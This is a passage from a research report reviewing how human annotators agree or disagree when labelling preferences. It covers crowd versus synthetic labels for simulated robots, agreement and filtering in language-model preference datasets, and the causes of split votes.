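For stand, ties became steadily rarer, and by the eighth round most pairs had high agreement. For walk and run, about as many pairs had low agreement as high agreement in the eighth round. Ties became less common until about the fifth round and then more common again, and in the last round the majority label was a tie about as often as a preference. The team thinks task difficulty may explain the difference between tasks, since even with the hand-written reward the walker takes longer to learn to walk or run than to stand. Two half-learned gaits may be hard to rank when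 neither looks right.

### Whose labels trained the better policy?

The team scored each policy by dividing its return on the hand-written reward by the benchmark policy's return at the same point in training, then averaging these ratios over time. A score of 1 means the policy did as well as the benchmark.

| Stage of training | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first round | Crowd | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
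| After the first round | Synthetic | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Steps 0 to 190,000 | Crowd | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Steps 0 to 190,000 | Synthetic | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Steps 190,000 to 500,000 | Crowd | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Steps 190,000 to 500,000 | Synthetic | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| All 500,000 steps | Crowd | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| All 500,000 steps | Synthetic | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.53 |

The first-round scores come from a separate test in which the crowd and the synthetic labeller judged the same pairs. New policies were trained on each set of labels for 20,000 steps, and the crowd's labels gave better results on all three tasks.

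People's labels worked better than the synthetic ones in the first round, but the two sources were almost level when averaged over the whole period of voting. After the last round, the synthetic labels were ahead by 0.07 on run, 0.11 on walk and 0.35 on stand. People agreed with one another far more in the last round than in the first, so high agreement evidently did not guarantee a good policy.

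Almost any policy could probably have scored near 1 for run at that point, because the benchmark policy had trained for only 30,000 steps and had probably learned very little. Such scores therefore don't show that the walker had learned to run. The benchmark had improved by 190,000 steps, which would explain why the crowd-trained policy averaged only 0.40 over that period.

The same problem weakens one of the paper's main conclusions, that labels don't have to match closely to produce similar policies. In the first round, the crowd's label matched the synthetic one on 71% of pairs for stand, 75% for walk and 58% for run. Metcalf and colleagues base their inference on run, which had the lowest match rate but also the smallest difference between the two policies' scores. But if neither policy had learned to run, their similar scores are little evidence about the labels. The match rates also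 understate how often the crowd and synthetic labels picked the same winner, because the synthetic labels included no ties and every crowd tie therefore counted as a mismatch.

The team also concludes that human labels help most on easy tasks, because the early lead was largest on walk, then stand, then run. That order doesn't fit their description elsewhere of stand as the easiest task, and three tasks are too few to establish a trend.

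### Why did the crowd's labels help early on?

Metcalf and colleagues attribute the early lead to ties. When a walker moves more or less at random, the total rewards of two clips differ slightly for reasons that no viewer would notice or care about. The synthetic labeller still marks one clip as better, and training pushes the two scores apart as though the difference mattered. When a crowd calls the pair a tie, training pulls the scores together.

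This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Both sources labelled the same pairs, so the difference must come from the labels. The crowd called ties, but it may also have chosen the opposite winner on some pairs, and the paper doesn't report how many mismatches were of each kind. People might have been better at spotting which random movement was a useful step towards standing.

To test this directly, researchers could let the synthetic labeller call a tie whenever two totals were close, or replace the crowd's ties with the synthetic labeller's choices, and then check whether the lead disappeared. B-Pref, a benchmark Lee and colleagues published in 2021, already included a scripted labeller that gives "equal" answers, and researchers still use it, for example in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026). Metcalf and colleagues used only the perfect labeller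 because it is the most common choice in the field.

The result also gives no evidence about soft labels. The team describes the crowd's "weaker preferences" as an advantage, but majority labels don't record how the votes split, so the weakness of a preference could affect the reward model only when the vote was tied.

### Why did synthetic labels win in the end?

The team attributes the late gap to people's inability to steer a policy once its behaviour resembles the target. The walk results fit this explanation, since people and the synthetic labeller agreed less often in the last two rounds of that task, roughly when the two policies began to diverge.

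The stand task is harder to explain this way. People agreed with the program slightly more towards the end, and with one another more than on the other tasks, yet the final gap was about three times as large as on walk. Metcalf and colleagues list among their main findings that labelling becomes challenging as behaviour approaches the target, but later take the rise in agreement as a sign that it becomes easier.

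Both could be true if people easily agreed on a standard other than the simulator's. The policy scores and the synthetic labels both come from the hand-written reward, so a crowd that consistently preferred a more natural posture would have high agreement, but its labels could still lead to a policy with a lower score.

There is some evidence that people judge by other standards. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a test in which five volunteers compared simulated robot clips with each clip's total reward displayed above it. In one type of close comparison, most of them chose the clip with the lower total, because a clip that earns a high reward can still look clumsy or indirect. In the Apple study, the policy trained to walk from human votes learned to run instead, since one frame shows it with both feet off the ground. It is hard to tell from the images whether the policy trained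 to run ever lifted both feet at once. Viewers may well accept a figure moving briskly forward as walking.

People's standards can also depend on how researchers train them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which one group learned to compare the total reward within each clip, as a synthetic labeller does, and another learned to compare regret, which is roughly how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. Reward functions learned from the regret group's preferences led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those learned from people who had neither lesson. Teaching people to use total reward had comparatively poor results. The match between human and synthetic labels may therefore depend on the instructions as well as on people's ability to see differences.

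Unlike the first-round test, the late comparison also has the crowd and the synthetic labeller judging different behaviour, because each policy produced its own clips after the first round. A small early difference in reward could lead one policy to explore movements that the other never tried, and the next round's votes would build on that. By step 190,000, the two reward models had learned from almost entirely different pairs. The final scores therefore reflect two whole training histories and can't show how much of the gap comes from the quality of the late votes.

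The gap opened after voting had stopped, while each policy trained for another 310,000 steps against a fixed reward model. Metcalf and colleagues say that the crowd's reward models generalised less well to new behaviour close to the target. Another possible explanation is that new votes had been correcting both reward models, and the crowd's model needed those corrections more. Collecting votes past step 190,000 would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

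### Did the pairs with the most agreement make better training data?

If disagreement were mainly noise, a reward model should learn more from pairs that people agree on. The team tested this with the first round of votes. They ranked the usable pairs by agreement, trained policies on the top 100 and the bottom 100, and compared them with policies trained on 100 random pairs. The last column of the table shows the synthetic labeller's first-round scores.

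| Task | Most agreed | Random | Least agreed | Synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Run | 1.08 | 1.01 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

The pairs with the least agreement produced the worst policy on every task, as expected when one or two votes may decide a label. But the pairs with the most agreement did worse than randomly chosen pairs on stand and much worse on walk. They did slightly better on run, but the difference was less than a standard deviation, and run is the task where scores are least meaningful. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that choosing the pairs with the highest agreement is not the best strategy.

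The test is weaker than it looks because the top 100 and bottom 100 pairs overlap. The team removed 27 pairs that people couldn't judge, which left 173, so the two sets had to share 27 pairs from the middle of the ranking. This makes the sets more alike and probably narrows the difference between them, but it doesn't explain why random pairs won.

The top set also included many unclear cases. Only about 30 pairs in each task had moderate agreement, so around 70 of the "most agreed" pairs fell short of that. The ranking also used all four answers, so a pair could score highly because nearly everyone called it a tie. Testing the 30 clearest pairs against 30 random ones would have addressed the question more directly, although 30 pairs may be too few to train on.

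The random scores are identical to the crowd's scores in the earlier first-round test, so they probably come from the same runs. Those runs used ten random draws, whereas each ranking produces only one top set and one bottom set. A random draw of 100 from 173 pairs would share about 58 with the top set on average, so on walk, exchanging about 42 pairs raised the score from 0.56 to 0.87. Either the exchanged pairs were very informative or the result is sensitive to the exact pairs in the set. The team gives no measure of spread for these scores that would help to decide between the two.

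One possible reason for the result is that people agree most when the difference between two clips is obvious. A reward model trained only on such pairs could learn to tell a fallen walker from an upright one without learning which of two upright postures is better. Random pairs would include some closer comparisons. The Apple team didn't test this idea, but a later experiment on robot arms is relevant to it.

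### Later experiments with human labels

No later study appears to have repeated the fifty-vote design. For *PAWS* (2026), ten people made 50 comparisons each on two simulated robot-arm tasks and had to pick a winner every time. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), participants rated clips one at a time, and the researchers trained a separate reward function for each person. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), where people choose suitable actions for a robot in everyday scenes, treats differences between participants as personal preference rather than error. Other research on crowds still simulates them, as Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez do in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

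*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) contains the largest set of real crowd labels for simulated robots. About 100 crowd workers with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning compared pairs of clips from 30 tasks, usually 2,000 pairs per task, and could call the clips equal. Their instructions gave more detail than the goal of each task. For a walking robot, for example, workers had to prefer a normal walk to a near-fall, even if the robot that nearly fell travelled further. Workers also studied five examples labelled by experts, and the team discarded labels from work that agreed too rarely with a sample of expert labels. On one driving task, these measures together raised agreement with the experts to 98%.

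Yuan and colleagues used the labels for offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed set of recordings and never acts during training. The policies trained on crowd and synthetic labels therefore learn from the same recordings, which avoids one weakness of the Apple study. The table gives the policies' average scores on nine locomotion datasets, where 100 is expert performance. IQL, CQL and TD3BC are standard offline learning algorithms, and each is shown with two reward model designs.

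| Algorithm | Reward model | Crowd labels | Synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Simple network | 73.3 | 73.7 |
| IQL | Transformer | 69.1 | 69.9 |
| CQL | Simple network | 50.1 | 50.9 |
| CQL | Transformer | 55.7 | 52.1 |
| TD3BC | Simple network | 51.9 | 74.8 |
| TD3BC | Transformer | 71.8 | 63.3 |

With IQL and CQL, the source of the labels made little difference. With TD3BC, synthetic labels were far better for one reward model, but crowd labels were better for the other. These averages come from only three runs per dataset, and one of the crowd scores averaged into the 51.9 has a standard deviation of 59 points, so the large gap may partly be chance. Still, the results suggest that whether human or synthetic labels work better depends on the learning algorithm, and Metcalf and colleagues tried only one.

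Crowd labels did better outside locomotion. They produced higher average scores on all five Atari games, although on three of them the lead was well within the variation between runs. In simulated driving, policies trained on crowd labels succeeded 71% of the time, against 63% for synthetic labels and 70% for a carefully hand-designed reward function. Most of that advantage came from left turns at a junction. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people judge a clip as a whole while synthetic labels are short-sighted, but they didn't test this separately.

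The datasets record two clips and one label for each comparison, so nobody can calculate a vote share from them. This limits what a test from September 2026 can show. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) compared five methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty and selecting pairs to label. With synthetic labels, three of the five led to significantly faster learning than random selection. With the labels from Yuan and colleagues, none did, and none predicted unseen labels well.

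Zhou and Biyik think the likely cause is that the crowd held several different preferences, which a model designed for a single annotator can't represent. They didn't test this, and checking it would require several votes per pair or a record of who cast each vote. Expert examples, detailed rules and filtering should also have removed some of the differences between workers.

Noise is another possible explanation. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, found that the same crowd labels matched the simulator's reward ranking on 73% of pairs for a running cheetah robot and 64% for a one-legged hopper, with ties making up 10–15% of labels. Only about 5–15% of the synthetic labels that Zhou and Biyik used were wrong. Not every mismatch in the crowd labels is an error, because workers had instructions to put a steady gait before distance. But even an excellent reward model can't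 predict votes that are partly random, and searching for the most informative pairs helps little if the answers are unreliable.

The Apple team also used disagreement among its reward models to choose which pairs people saw. Researchers have mostly measured the benefits of such methods with synthetic labels, and the 2026 result gives some reason to doubt that the methods help as much with real crowds.

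### Perfect agreement and a drawer that stayed shut

Bakshi and Bose also trained reward models on the crowd labels and used them to control robots through planning. At every step, a planner simulates 256 sequences of actions, scores them with the reward model, and acts on a weighted average of them. A "temperature" setting determines how heavily the average weights the highest scores. On the cheetah, a planner that weighted them heavily achieved a true return of 262, compared with 480 for one that weighted them less. When the planner used the simulator's real reward instead of the learned one, the heavier weighting raised the return from 884 to 980. The crowd's reward model was useful up to a point but became misleading when the planner weighted its highest scores too heavily, similar to what happened to the Apple policies after voting ended. On the hopper, the heavier weighting also lowered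 the return, from 468 to 356, but it did so with the real reward too, so the crowd labels can't be the only cause.

The clearest result comes from a task in which a robot arm had to open a drawer. The two researchers labelled pairs of clips themselves, without knowing the rewards, and could answer "can't tell". Each judged 300 pairs, including 100 that they both judged. They both picked a winner on 73 of those shared pairs and agreed on every one. Their choices also matched the simulator's ranking on nearly 98% of the pairs where they picked a winner.

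These labels are excellent by the usual standards. A reward model trained on one researcher's 300 pairs predicted unseen labels with 97% accuracy, the highest in the study. But when the planner searched hard for behaviour that the model scored highly, it never opened the drawer in 20 runs. The policy it started from, which copied successful demonstrations, opened the drawer in 10 out of 10 runs.

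The trouble seems to lie in the 55 pairs that the researcher couldn't decide. Bakshi and Bose relabelled the same 300 pairs in several ways:

- With every pair in its true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs.
- With 55 random pairs removed, it also succeeded in 6 of 10.
- With only the pairs that the researcher had decided, all in their true order, it never succeeded.

The planner lacked information about which behaviour was better in the closest pairs. Losing 55 pairs did no harm in itself, and neither did the researcher's few mistakes. Everyone can agree about the easy comparisons, and a reward model trained on them can predict such comparisons almost perfectly, but the robot's success depends on differences that people can't see.

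This supports the Apple team's explanation of the late gap better than their own data do. When the same two people compared the planner's candidate plans, which were all variations on a competent movement, they called about 70% of the pairs ties. It also suggests that ties could help early in training, when two random movements may differ in ways that don't matter, and hurt later, when a small difference between two nearly successful movements can determine whether the hand reaches the handle.

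The evidence is limited because the two annotators were also the researchers, each relabelling had only ten runs, and the experiments used a planner instead of a trained policy. On another task, in which the arm slides a plate, 300 human labels produced a much higher return under hard search than synthetic labels on the same pairs (1,066 against 499), even though the annotator had called 17% of the pairs ties.

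## How much do annotators agree about language model responses?

In most studies, two people who compare the same pair of language model responses give the same answer about 60–80% of the time. Guessing would produce 50% agreement if there were no ties. If every pair split in the same proportion, 72% agreement would mean that votes on each pair split about 83 to 17. Pairs judged by more than one person usually have two to five votes, far fewer than the fifty in the Apple walker experiment.

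### Measured levels

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports that two contractors hired by OpenAI to compare summaries of Reddit posts agreed 72% of the time. The contractors answered on a nine-point scale, but the team counted only which summary each person favoured and left out answers of indifference.

The paper also reports 77% agreement for two different measurements. Taking the majority of three contractors' votes raised their agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. In another test, on summaries from one small model, individual contractors agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so this isn't evidence that the contractors were more reliable than the researchers.

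Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, checked the site's user votes by having two graduate students judge a sample of 160 of the same comparisons. The students looked up facts and spent three to five minutes on each one. Users agreed with them on 73–83% of comparisons.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual annotators' votes for two 2024 datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2's annotators rated each response separately, so Zhang and colleagues took the difference between a person's ratings of two responses as that person's preference. Agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

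These older figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the responses came from much weaker models than today's. Several newer datasets also have more than one vote per pair:

- Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, collected two votes on each of 720 pairs from a public Anthropic dataset.
- *GDPval* (2025) tests AI models on professional work. Experts from the relevant occupation spent over an hour on each comparison and agreed 71% of the time.
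- *TaP* (2025) reports agreement of nearly 80% between people on 300 sampled pairs, after some exclusions.
- For *MER 2026* (2026), three annotators compared two descriptions of the emotions in a video. They reached a consensus on 380 of 1,000 pairs.

| Dataset | Year | Annotators | Votes per pair | Answers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 2020 | Trained contractors | Usually 1, more on a shared subset | Nine-point scale, reduced to a winner | 72% |
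| Chatbot Arena sample | 2024 | Site users and two graduate students | 3 | A, B, tie, both bad | 73–83% between users and students |
| HelpSteer2 | 2024 | About 1,000 US crowd workers | 3–5 | Two separate ratings from 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 2024 | Crowd workers from the same vendor | 3–5 | Six grades, no tie | Weighted kappa 0.489 before filtering, 0.878 after |
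| MultiPref | 2024 | Crowd workers and screened experts | 2 from each pool | Five grades, including a tie | Weighted kappa 0.268 |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | 2025 | 33 people on a graduate course | 2 | A, B or neither, with strength | 59%, weighted kappa 0.40 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | Over 6,400 people, many of them specialists | 3–5, of which 3 kept | Six grades, no tie | Weighted kappa 0.890 after filtering |
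| *GDPval* | 2025 | Professionals | At least 2 | Ranking of two or more pieces of work | 71% |
| *MER 2026* | 2026 | Five annotators who passed a test | 3 | A, B, tie | Consensus on 38% of pairs |

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset that should eventually allow more precise estimates of agreement. It has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and at least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 already had several people judge the same pair, so the advance is the number of people, although the dataset's creators call it the first preference dataset in which annotators share prompts. Annotators chose the best of four responses, so two people choosing at random would agree only 25% of the time.

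Agreement between people is also limited by how consistent each person is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the true overall rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. Still, if people repeat their own choices only about 70% of the time, 72% agreement between different people may be close to the highest possible on such questions.

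### Why the figures can't be ranked

The datasets in the table differ in so many ways that a higher number doesn't mean more reliable annotators.

How ties are counted has a large effect on measured agreement. Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators gave the same answer on 59% of pairs, but agreement on the same votes rises to 81% if "no preference" counts as compatible with either winner. In MultiPref, about 26% of answers are ties, according to *ResponseRank* (2025), which excludes pairs with very long responses. If two annotators each called ties at random at that rate, exactly one of them would call a tie on 39% of pairs. The Reddit figure leaves out indifferent answers, and the annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference had no tie option.

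Agreement rates also fall as more people have to agree. With two options and a typical split of 83 to 17, two annotators agree 72% of the time, but three are unanimous only 58% of the time. The 38% in *MER 2026* presumably reflects unanimity among three people who could also call a tie, so it may indicate less disagreement than it seems to.

On graded scales, quadratic weighted kappa tends to be higher when annotators use the ends of the scale, because ratings there increase the disagreement expected by chance and so make small differences count for less. In HelpSteer3-Preference, one vendor's annotators often gave strong preferences, and kappa was between 0.894 and 0.897 on their three subsets. Another vendor's annotators, who judged the multilingual responses, more often chose "slightly better", and kappa was 0.857. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained people differently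 or that the multilingual prompts were easier. The lower kappa doesn't necessarily mean that annotators disagreed more often about which response was better.

Which of two datasets has more disagreement can depend on how disagreement is defined. Zhang and colleagues counted response pairs on which annotators chose opposite winners, excluding pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. By this measure, annotators disagreed on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. But HelpSteer2 had more pairs on which annotators strongly preferred opposite responses (15%, compared with 11% in MultiPref).

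Agreement also depends on how hard the pairs are to judge. In the summarisation project, agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient contractors on the hardest pairs to 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Chiang and colleagues' pairs were probably easy, because each compared GPT-4-Turbo with a weaker model, and GPT-4-Turbo won 76–89% of the time, depending on who judged. Two closely matched models would probably have produced less agreement.

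What annotators are asked can affect their agreement more than anything else. In *MKA* (2026), experts checked AI-generated professional work against pass-or-fail criteria, such as whether a calculated value was correct, and agreed on 99.8% of verdicts. In *GDPval*, experts judged which piece of work was better overall, and the same type of measure gave 71% agreement. In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025), the same annotators answered three questions about text written to match an author's style. Their agreement was 0.78 on content, 0.64 on style and 0.40 on copy-editing.

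### How filtering raises agreement

The kappas near 0.9 in the table come from data that researchers had filtered for agreement. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.489 for the raw votes in HelpSteer2-Preference. Keeping the three closest votes and removing the most divided pairs raised it to 0.843, and dropping pairs that averaged zero raised it to 0.878.

Selecting the most similar votes would raise agreement even if the votes contained no information. If five annotators tossed coins to choose between A and B, at least three would always match, so keeping the three closest votes would produce perfect agreement. The effect is weaker with six grades or with fewer than five votes, but agreement still rises. The increase from 0.489 to 0.843 therefore can't show that the remaining votes are more accurate.

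Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, describe a similar rise for ratings of how helpful a single response was:

1. Kappa was 0.465 at first.
2. It reached 0.706 after the team clarified the instructions, kept the three closest ratings and removed annotators who often disagreed with others.
3. It reached 0.791 after the team dropped about 10% of the samples, where ratings still differed by more than two points.

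By the end, the team and its vendor had excluded about half of all annotations. Clearer instructions may well have produced a real improvement, but they came in the same step as the filtering, so the figures don't show how much each contributed.

The same ratings also show the prevalence problem. Kappa for coherence was only 0.428 after all the filtering, and the average score was 3.64 out of 4. Nearly all the responses were coherent, so there were few differences for annotators to agree about.

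Other datasets contain only pairs on which enough annotators agreed. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduces a benchmark of 1,800 pairs of creative writing, which includes only pairs where at least two of three experts preferred the same text. Agreement in such a dataset overstates how often experts would agree about creative writing in general.

### Do experts and crowd workers choose the same responses?

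Expertise doesn't reliably produce agreement. In the Chatbot Arena sample, the two graduate students agreed on 89.8% of comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B, well above their 73% and 78% agreement with users. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of that gap to users who overlooked factual errors. But when the weaker model was GPT-3.5-Turbo, one student agreed with users more often (83.1%) than with the other student (79.4%).

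MultiPref's creators assumed that annotators did not vary within the expert group or the crowd group. In *Whose Gold?* (August 2026), Jha found that the two experts who compared a pair of responses gave different answers 50.1% of the time. This includes pairs where one expert called a tie and the other picked a winner, so the experts chose opposite winners less often than that.

When a pool's two votes differ, there is no majority, so the label depends on a tie-breaking rule. Jha avoided this problem by using only the 2,885 pairs (27.6%) on which the experts agreed with each other and the crowd workers did too. The two pools had different labels on 23.6% of these pairs. They chose opposite winners on 9.2%, and in the remaining disagreements one pool called a tie.

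Jha repeated the test with human votes from MT-Bench, an older chatbot benchmark. The benchmark's creators and the experts they recruited gave different labels on 30.5% of 246 comparable items and chose opposite winners on 8.5%.

Jha treats the 9.2% as a minimum because members of a pool probably agree with each other more often on easier pairs. The pools pick opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of all 10,461 pairs in MultiPref, depending on the tie-breaking rule. The 2.5% comes from calling every split pool a tie, so it counts the same 265 or so pairs as the 9.2% but divides them by the whole dataset.

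The 9.2% could arise even if experts and crowd workers had the same preferences. Suppose all four annotators came from one pool, in which 80% preferred the same response in every pair. Two randomly chosen groups of two would still choose opposite winners on about 11% of the pairs where both groups were unanimous. Shuffling MultiPref's votes between experts and crowd workers and recalculating the rate would show how much of the 9.2% comes from a difference between the two groups. Jha doesn't report such a test.

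### Why did the model ranking stay the same?

Expert and crowd labels ranked the six models in MultiPref in the same order, as they did for the six models in MT-Bench. A model's rank depends on its average result over many comparisons, so reversals in its favour can cancel out those against it.

The cancellation was incomplete. Switching from expert to crowd labels changed the MultiPref models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Two neighbouring models swap places if the lower one gains on the higher one by more than the gap between them. Jha estimates that the difference between two models' changes has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The gaps between neighbours were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points, so the closest pair had about a 38% chance of swapping but happened not to.

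With more models in the same 20-point range, the gaps would be smaller. Jha calculated the chance of at least one swap if the models were evenly spaced. The third column below, added for this report, gives the chance that a single pair of neighbouring models would swap, assuming a normal distribution.

| Models | Gap between neighbours | Chance that a given pair swaps | Chance of at least one swap |
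|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 6% | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 20% | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 34% | 99.97% |

A ranking of twenty models has nineteen neighbouring pairs, each with about a one-in-three chance of swapping, so at least one swap is very likely. Public rankings often have many models with similar scores, and the gaps between neighbours may be even smaller. However, a single swap between neighbours changes a list of twenty only slightly.

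The exact probabilities are less certain than they look. Jha supports them by resampling the real six-model data, which changed the ranking 28% of the time, the same rate as in the calculation. But the calculation assumes equal gaps, while one pair in the real ranking has a 38% chance of swapping by itself, so the match is partly a coincidence. The general conclusion doesn't depend on the match, because smaller gaps and more pairs both make a swap more likely.

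The tie-breaking rule could matter more than the choice of pool. Four of the five rules that Jha tried left the ranking of the six models unchanged. The fifth, which chose A over a tie and a tie over B, changed the rank of four models. Jha attributes this to an imbalance in the dataset, where B was favoured 1.78 times as often as A.

### What this could mean for reward models

A ranking uses averages, but a reward model trains on the label of each pair. Jha therefore conjectures that the choice of annotator pool could affect a reward model even when it leaves a ranking unchanged, but didn't train any reward models to test this. Random reversals might partly cancel out in a reward model too, since it learns from many similar pairs, but a consistent difference between experts and crowd workers would not cancel out.

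Jha tested language models as judges, another use that depends on individual labels. Three open-weight models all agreed with the crowd's majority more often than with the experts', by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. How often an AI judge is found to agree with people therefore depends partly on which people the researchers hired. Swapping the order of the responses had a larger effect, reversing the judges' preferences on 24–45% of pairs.

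### Does comparing responses produce more agreement than scoring them?

Researchers often collect comparisons because they expect people to be more consistent when they choose between two responses than when they score each one alone. Dsouza and Kovatchev tested this by having each annotator score responses individually from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compare the same responses in pairs. They then worked out which response in each pair the annotator had scored higher.

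| Measure | Scored alone | Compared |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer, including "no preference" | 54% | 59% |
| Opposite winners | 14% | 19% |
| Weighted kappa for the preferred response | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Weighted kappa for the full scale | 0.48 | 0.43 |

Comparing responses produced more matching answers than scoring them, but annotators also picked opposite winners more often. This is probably because they often gave two responses the same score, which counts as no preference. The kappas for the preferred response are almost equal, and with 720 pairs the difference could easily be chance. The kappas for the full scale aren't directly comparable, because two people can agree that both responses are poor without agreeing on which is better.

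The format changed which pairs annotators disagreed about. Only about a quarter of the pairs with large disagreements in one format also had them in the other. Annotators gave the same preference in both formats just 60% of the time, which is about as often as they agreed with one another within a format.

HelpSteer2 provides some evidence that annotators agree more when they compare responses directly than when they rate them. Its annotators rated both responses in a pair and then compared them. Kappa was 0.389 for preferences that Zhang and colleagues derived from the ratings and 0.489 for the direct comparisons. But the scales differed, only the ratings allowed ties, and different teams calculated the two figures, so the question format may not explain the whole gap.

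The strongest evidence that comparisons produce more agreement than ratings comes from art. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 experts to judge 150 Chinese paintings by both comparison and rating. Five experts judged each of three categories of painting on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. The team measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when everyone ranks the items in the same order and would average 0.2 for five experts with unrelated rankings. W was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, equivalent to average rank correlations between two experts of about 0.74 and 0.62. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality.

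Those figures describe agreement between whole rankings, not between single votes. For each quality, an expert gave 50 ratings but made 612 comparisons, so each painting appeared in about 24 comparisons and mistakes could average out. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons still did better with equal numbers of judgements. They also cite a machine translation study by Song and colleagues, in which people agreed more when comparing translations side by side than when marking errors in each one.

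Comparison may therefore help most when each item is compared many times and researchers combine the results into a ranking. In preference data for language models, each response typically appears in only one comparison. Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment, which is closer to that situation, found little difference between the two formats.

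## Why do people split over the same pair?

A user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other is 53, and fifty annotators split 25 to 25. The responses are a real example from MultiPref that Zhang and colleagues quote, but the votes are hypothetical. At least three things could explain such a split:

- All fifty annotators guess.
- Half of them firmly want a detailed answer and half firmly want a short one.
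- All fifty would be happy with either response, but the form makes them choose.

The vote share is 0.50 in all three cases. Asking the same people other questions would help tell the cases apart, but collecting more votes wouldn't, because 500 annotators would also split about evenly.

| What annotators do | Same response on a repeat | Same response with the sides swapped | If "both acceptable" is an option | On other long-versus-short pairs |
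|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | About 50% | About 50% | Answers stay scattered | No pattern |
| Belong to two camps | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Few choose it | The same people want short answers |
| Accept both and pick at random | About 50% | About 50% | Most choose it | No pattern |
| Accept both and pick the left-hand one | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0% | Most choose it | Choices follow position, not length |

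Asking annotators to judge the same pair again can make a habit of picking one side look like a real difference in preference. If the sides are randomized across annotators, people who always pick the left-hand response will split evenly as a crowd, yet each will make the same choice when the layout is repeated. Swapping the sides the second time reveals the habit, because these people will then choose the other response. Neither kind of repeat distinguishes guessing from finding both responses acceptable, so annotators also need a tie or "both acceptable" option. To find out whether the same people vote together on many pairs, researchers need a record of who cast each vote.

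Real crowds are probably a mixture of annotators with firm preferences and annotators who choose at random. If a fraction f have firm preferences and the rest toss a coin each time, the share who repeat their choice when shown the same pair again is f + (1 − f)/2. A rate of 80% would mean that 60% had firm preferences.

### Disagreement about whether there is a difference

When annotators can call a tie, they often disagree about whether either response is better rather than about which one is. In a test from *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers, and the researchers excluded one who agreed less with the others. Among the remaining five, 63% of disagreements were between someone who called a tie and someone who picked a winner. When two people both picked a winner, their kappa averaged 0.68, equivalent to about 84% raw agreement if each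 side is chosen equally often.

A form without a tie option, such as the one for HelpSteer2-Preference, hides this kind of disagreement. In that dataset, when two responses had the same helpfulness score, the final label still favoured one of them 45.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues see this as some evidence that comparisons reveal finer differences than ratings, but it is weak evidence because random choices could produce a similar figure. If every annotator picked at random between the two "slightly better" grades, the final label, which averages the three closest votes, would favour one response 25% of the time with three annotators, 62.5% with four and 100% with five.

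### Ten causes of disagreement

In *Diverging Preferences* (ICML 2025), Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in the responses themselves. They sampled pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 on which annotators had chosen opposite winners, and developed a list of causes from 100 pairs in each dataset. Three of them then coded 50 new pairs from each to see whether they would assign the same causes.

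| Class | Cause | What annotators may disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | What the user is asking for | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | Whether to use paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | How much the reader already knows | 10% | 10% |
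| Refusals | Safety | Whether a request is too risky to answer | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | Whether the model should say it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Comply or refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Refuse or refuse | How to decline | 20% | 0% |
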